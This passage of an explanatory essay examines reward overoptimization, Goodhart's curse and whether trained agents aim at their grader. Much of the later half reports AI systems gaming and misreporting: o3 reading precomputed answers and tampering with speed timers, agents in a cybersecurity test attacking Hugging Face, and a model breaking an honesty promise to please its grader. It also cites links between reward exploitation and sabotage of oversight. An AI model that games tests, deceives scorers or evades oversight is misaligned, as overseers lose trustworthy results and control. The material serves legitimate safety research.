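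Developers can't rely on DPO's training measures to detect a drop in summary quality. Rafailov and colleagues found that the quality of a model's summaries had little relation to how well the model fitted its training objective or how accurately its implicit reward predicted preferences.

*Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) explains how DPO can make the right response less likely, based on tests of 16 DPO settings on simulated customer-service tasks. DPO rewards increasing the likelihood of the right response relative to the wrong one. If training makes the right response 10 times less likely and the wrong one 1,000 times less likely, that ratio grows even though the model gives the right response less often. One setting improved performance in three areas, while another reduced the banking score to 0.01.

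### Maximization inside the learning rule

An agent can also overrate options using its own estimates. In Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, an agent estimates the total future reward of each action in each situation. After every action, it moves that action's estimate towards the reward it just received plus the highest estimate among the actions now available. Thrun and Schwartz described the resulting overestimation in 1993.

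Suppose the agent reaches a situation with ten actions, all truly worth 0. If its estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages about 1.54, as in Smith and Winkler's case with ten equal options. If the agent values future rewards at 90% of present ones, it will update its estimate of the previous action's value towards about 1.39, although that action is also worth 0. The error can then spread to still earlier actions.

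Hado van Hasselt proposed Double Q-learning as a remedy in 2010. It keeps two sets of estimates, using one to choose the best action and the other to evaluate it. If their errors are independent, the second estimate averages 0 in the example. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) shows that errors from any source can bias ordinary Q-learning upward and that the bias increases with the number of actions.

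The bias can also change what the agent does. *The Mean-Squared Error of Double Q-Learning* (2020) describes a game where going right ends the game and going left leads to one of many other positions. Both moves are worth nothing, but after a few games, an agent using Q-learning is very likely to go left. Double Q-learning doesn't have this problem.

Q-learning has no separate grader, and the agent doesn't aim for high estimates for their own sake. It therefore supports the defenders' claim that selection can cause overestimation without grader-optimization. But overestimates can reduce the agent's reward, so it can learn from getting less than it estimated. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) notes that Double DQN, which adapts the remedy to larger systems that use neural networks, only partly reduces the bias.

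### Where the decline is small or absent

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls overoptimization remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) says that curves that rise and then fall are common in direct methods. Both describe the general trend fairly, but there are exceptions.

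In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no overoptimization. IPO trains the model toward a fixed gap between the preferred and rejected answers instead of always rewarding a larger one. The smallest model began to decline almost immediately under all three training methods.

Best-of-n accuracy doesn't always decline as n grows, either. In *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), a strong language model's accuracy levelled off after only a few answers, while a weaker model's kept rising as the number of answers increased. A weak model may produce no correct answer in a small sample, and a larger sample is more likely to contain one for the reward model to choose.

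A developer's report on its own model, *Thomson* (2026), also found an improvement after two stages of DPO. The researchers gave the model between one and many attempts at tasks it hadn't seen in training, and recorded the best result. The trained model did better than its starting point for every number of attempts they tried. They used DPO only to prepare the model for reinforcement learning, so this doesn't show the effect of continuing DPO for much longer.

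*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) offers an explanation for some of these differences by treating best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct and wrong answers. If both groups' scores are normally distributed, wrong answers can win in a large sample when their scores vary much more, much as the bad options did in Yudkowsky's example.

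The effect of model size remains unclear. Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, using the same reward model. The larger one gained less from optimization, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Rafailov and colleagues found that larger models overoptimized less. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) lists both results alongside an earlier, conflicting finding that more capable agents often earned higher proxy rewards and lower true rewards.

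## Do trained systems search by an evaluation, and do they aim at the grade?

Some trained networks search ahead, although the best-known studies don't show that they choose plans by an internal score. When Turner wrote his essays in 2022, there was little evidence that trained agents aim at grades. There is now a fair amount, mostly from language models trained heavily on coding tasks.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

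Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine, includes a policy network that takes in a position and gives a probability for each move in a single pass. The full engine adds a hand-written search, but the policy network could play well without it by recognizing familiar patterns alone.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found that the policy network does look ahead in some positions. They chose puzzles that it solves, each with a single best line of play that is hard to find without considering later moves. They report three results:

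- Changing the network's activations (the numbers it computes internally) had an unusually large effect on its choice when the change was on the squares of future moves.
- Some attention heads, which carry information from one square to another, linked the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones.
- A simple probe, a small model that reads the activations, could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy when Leela found a single best line.

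The first result matters most here because changing the activations tests whether the network's choice depends on them, while a probe can detect information that the network never uses.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though its look-ahead varies a lot with the position. He also found evidence that it considers several possible sequences of moves. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the earlier tests on "forgotten" puzzles, where the network seems to find the winning line partway through its computation but then plays a different move. In these puzzles, learned priors (general expectations about good moves) override the look-ahead.

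Considering several sequences is close to comparing options, but the network might produce each move in a sequence by predicting it from the ones before, as in the theory of pattern completion. To show that it chooses by an evaluation, researchers would also need to find something that rates the sequences and show that the ratings decide the move. Even then, a single pass allows only limited comparison, so most of the selection would still have happened during training.

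### Plans in Sokoban and cheese in mazes

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent called DRC, whose designers gave it neither a model of the game nor a planning procedure. They looked in its activations for concepts that a planner would need, and traced how it built plans from them. When they altered the plans inside the network, the agent's behaviour changed.

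The plans appeared during training when the agent began to benefit from extra computation before acting. Its method strongly resembled parallel bidirectional search, which extends paths forward from the start and backward from the goal until they meet.

This is stronger evidence of search than the chess results, but the search may need little evaluation. A bidirectional search must detect when two paths have met, which it can do without scoring each path. Sokoban also has a clear test of success, because every box is either on a marked square or not. The agent could therefore search many paths without badly overrating any of them.

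Shard theorists have studied a simpler system, a network that guides a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) describes parts of the network that track where the cheese is. The researchers could redirect the mouse by replacing the activations in those parts with activations from another maze. But when the replacements came from mazes with cheese at the bottom right, the mouse usually headed for the top right.

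The network seems to have learned at least two influences on the mouse's movement, one towards the cheese and one towards the corner where cheese used to be. This fits shard theory's view that values can affect behavior in some situations and not in others. It is also a small example of wrongly learned values, since nobody intended the mouse to head for an empty corner.

### Does more reasoning mean more exploitation?

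None of these studies looked inside a language model. Leela is a transformer, the type of network that most language models use, so language models could in principle learn the same kind of look-ahead. Many language models also reason in writing before they answer, which lets them propose and compare far more options than they could in one pass through the network.

If a wider search were enough to produce Goodhart's curse, models that reason for longer should exploit their instructions more often. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tests this in eight settings where a model can score well by doing something its developers or users didn't intend. In one, a model acting as a customer service agent can avoid sending a hostile customer the link for rating its work. In another, a file that should contain a task is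 empty, and the model can score well with an invented answer because the scoring program checks only the format.

They compared low and high reasoning effort in six models. For some of the models, this meant 2,480 and 16,000 tokens (short pieces of text). All six exploited their instructions more often with high effort, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Every model had at least one setting where more reasoning led to less exploitation, and the two Claude models exploited their instructions the most, or nearly the most, with no reasoning. Longer reasoning can help a model find a loophole, but it also gives the model time to decide against using it.

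Training made a clearer difference. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. All four exploited their instructions more often afterward, by between 32% and 170%. On average, the rate rose by 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Part of the increase may be due to greater ability, since some of the models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to cheat before this training.

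### Reward is not the optimization target

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, disputed the common view that reinforcement learning produces agents that want reward. That view is often used to explain why training would make a model exploit its instructions more. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. A person who would rather have the pleasure of pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure fits this definition. An agent can fit it without explicitly representing reward or searching for it.

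Turner expected agents to have at most a secondary interest in reward. He later specified that he meant agents trained with model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network directly to make rewarded actions more likely. This excludes methods such as Q-learning.

His argument starts from what reward does during training. Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever computations led the robot to do that, and these were probably about trash. Later the robot learns what the button does. If it cares about trash, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would only train the robot to press buttons and wouldn't get any trash put away.

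Developers select agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that this need not produce agents that want reward, just as evolution selected for spreading genes but didn't produce people who care mainly about that. As with diamonds and clear stones, selection for reward selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies it, such as reaching a goal.

This refutes the claim that selection must produce reward optimizers, but selection still might produce them, because a reward-seeking agent also passes the test of always earning reward. Varied training could even favour reward-seeking. Solving mazes, writing sonnets and fixing programs take different skills, but working out what the grader rewards helps with all of them. Turner mentioned this possibility in the essay, and added that such training selects just as strongly for doing the rewarded tasks.

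One of his other arguments has aged badly. He thought an agent would learn to care about other things before it knew anything about reward. Language models, however, have already read about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. Turner has since withdrawn this argument, and he now thinks reward optimization is more likely than he did in 2022. (He had warned in the original essay that he hadn't yet analysed models trained on text first.)

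### Agents that exploit their tests

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has recorded many cases of reward hacking, which it defines broadly as any way of cheating on a task to get a higher score. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) deals mainly with OpenAI's o3. When o3 was asked to write a fast program, it wrote one that looked up the correct answer the scoring system had already computed and interfered with how the program's speed was measured.

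METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on one set of tasks. Reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on another set, where the model could see the entire scoring function. On one task in that second set, o3 eventually did it in every run. METR warns that it may have missed many cases.

Ignorance of what people wanted doesn't explain all of this. When METR asked o3 whether its plan for the fast program followed the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried this. It still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts when the prompt presented the task as helping scientists and having real-world consequences, though METR admits that o3 could probably tell the situation was artificial.

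A year later, cheating was common enough to make a model's abilities hard to measure. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person would take) that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) reported three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
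| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. METR considers none of the estimates robust, and says that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. Anyone who compares models by the score that counts cheating as success could choose the model that is better at cheating.

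In the most serious case, in July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, concludes that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. They wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had reached their answers.

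The investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. Their data also omitted a small part of the relevant activity. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say any removal important to their conclusions is noted.

### Three explanations for the same behaviour

An agent that exploits a test may be aiming at the grade. It may also have picked up habits in training that happened to work, such as looking for an answer file. Or it may want to complete the task, but understand "the task" as whatever the scorer counts. These explanations lead to different expectations:

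| Situation | Aim at the grade | Learned habits | Wish to complete the task as scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent learns that the grader rewards something else | It changes its behaviour | It mostly carries on as before | It changes its behaviour |
| An unfamiliar loophole appears | It looks for it and uses it | It probably misses it | It uses it if that seems to count as finishing |
| The agent can raise its grade without doing any task | It does so | It does so only if training involved something similar | It doesn't |

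Some of METR's evidence suggests that the cheating is a learned habit. On one programming task, o3 often wrote code that assumed the answers were available and tried to read them, although there were none. METR counted this as reward hacking because it looked like behavior learned in training. METR also points out that its evaluations give a model no reward, so the cheating must carry over from training.

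Habits can't easily explain the July incident, where agents worked for days on a problem specific to that scorer. If METR is right about their motives, the agents were acting on a belief about what the scorer would accept. Many also had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, so honest work wouldn't have earned a pass.

Turner prefers something like the third explanation for earlier cases. Replying as TurnTrout to OpenAI's work on reward hacking, he said its model was optimizing for things like passing the tests, not for reward in his sense. He later distinguished reward optimization, where an agent pursues the reward signal for its own sake, from specification gaming, where it finds an unintended way to earn a high reward. He thought nearly everything people had observed by 2025 was specification gaming. He also pointed to an experiment at Anthropic in which researchers gradually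 encouraged a model to tamper with its own reward function, and the model did so in far fewer than 1% of about 33,000 trials.

Some readers of his later essay doubted that the distinction mattered much. One said that the two kinds of agent would behave alike except in rare cases where an agent could overwrite the reward. Another described an AI system that was supposed to make a program fast but altered the timer to show zero, and asked whether the timer was part of the reward function or just something the function reads, like a camera. A commenter answered that it was something the function reads, but agreed that some cases would be borderline.

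Turner's distinction matters less for Goodhart's curse than whether the agent looks for new flaws in the measure. An agent whose goal is to pass the tests by any means has a reason to search for errors in them, even if it has never considered reward.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Behaviour alone often can't tell us what an agent is aiming at, just as evaluation-child and value-child were hard to tell apart at first.

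Researchers at Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI found a way to tell an agent that wants to please its grader from one that wants to do as its developers intended. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They measure it like this:

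1. Generate thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, which describe a grader that rewards one kind of behaviour and another authority that prefers the opposite. The authority might be users or OpenAI's leadership.
2. Train one copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on documents that swap the two preferences.
3. Give both copies the same tasks and compare what they do.

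They don't simply put the grader's preference in the prompt, because a model might disbelieve it or recognize a test. They include a second authority because a model that learns what the grader likes may infer that users like it too. For a behaviour f, they calculate:

gap = (rate of f when the grader wants f and the other authority doesn't) − (rate of f when the other authority wants f and the grader doesn't)

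A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

They then tested versions of o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning aimed at its capabilities, before any safety training. In one task, the model has promised its supervisor to be honest but can finish the job only by breaking the promise:

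| Version of o3 | Breaks the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Breaks the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

For the early version, the odds of breaking the promise are about twice as high in the first condition as in the second. For the late version they are about 68 times as high. (The researchers mostly use odds to compare results, because a rate that is already near 0% or 100% can't change much.)

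The 9% is the most informative figure, because a fixed habit of finishing tasks would have led the model to break its promise in both conditions. Obedience to the developers can't explain the 9% either, because in that condition the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time before the researchers trained it on any documents, so the belief that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour.

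Højmark and colleagues also measured unimportant choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader rose on average during training, while its preferences between the other authorities changed little. The size of the rise varied by evaluation.

The experiment is good evidence that fixed habits aren't the whole explanation, but it doesn't distinguish a model that aims at the grade from one that aims to complete the task as scored, because new beliefs about the grader would change what counts as success for both. It also doesn't show whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to its values. The results come from coding tasks and from models without safety training, and the experiment can't rule out an unnoticed difference between the sets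 of documents.

Training a model into the habit of exploiting tests may also make it aim more at what its grader prefers. The researchers compared OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b with a version trained to exploit tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferences was 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the trained version.

According to Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic reported in November 2025 that learning to exploit rewards can lead to other misbehaviour, including sabotage of oversight. Højmark and colleagues add that inoculation prompting, which tells a model during training that such exploits are acceptable, partly prevents this other misbehaviour. If so, the same rewards can produce different motives depending on how the model understands what it is doing. That would support Turner's view that reward shapes an agent without determining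 its goals.

### Thoughts about graders

Models also mention graders in their written reasoning. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) studies "metagaming", which is reasoning about how a situation is graded or overseen. OpenAI found that metagaming increased during part of o3's capabilities training, both in games and in tests of ability and alignment.

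A model's statements about reward are hard to interpret. Turner points out that "to get a higher reward" may be loose language for doing well, or an imitation of how AI systems talk in the model's training text. Models can also act on beliefs about a grader without mentioning the grader. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the two versions of o3 reasoned openly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%.

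Evidence from inside the networks avoids some of these problems. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. Anthropic also found an internal representation of graders in Claude Fable 5. Suppressing this representation changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

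This last result bears on both questions because it suggests that the model has an internal representation of the grader that affects what it does. It doesn't show that the model rates several plans by their expected grade and picks the best. To show that, researchers would also need the kind of evidence that Bush and colleagues found in Sokoban, which they could seek by identifying the plans a language model considers and changing their predicted grades.

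Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't turn a system into a reward optimizer unless something else, such as exposure to writing about AI, contributes. A system would count as evidence against this prediction only if it chose reward over completing the task more than 70% of the time in varied situations and tried to influence the reward signal itself. The o3 experiment doesn't meet this standard because the model only chose between two ways of acting on a task. The July incident comes closer because the agents were trying to deceive the scorer, but nobody offered them a choice between a high score and a completed task.

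Safety training may reduce this behaviour, but it could also teach a model which behaviour its graders now reward. METR makes a similar point about GPT-5.6 Sol. It was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, and says it could become more worried if later models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to hide it.
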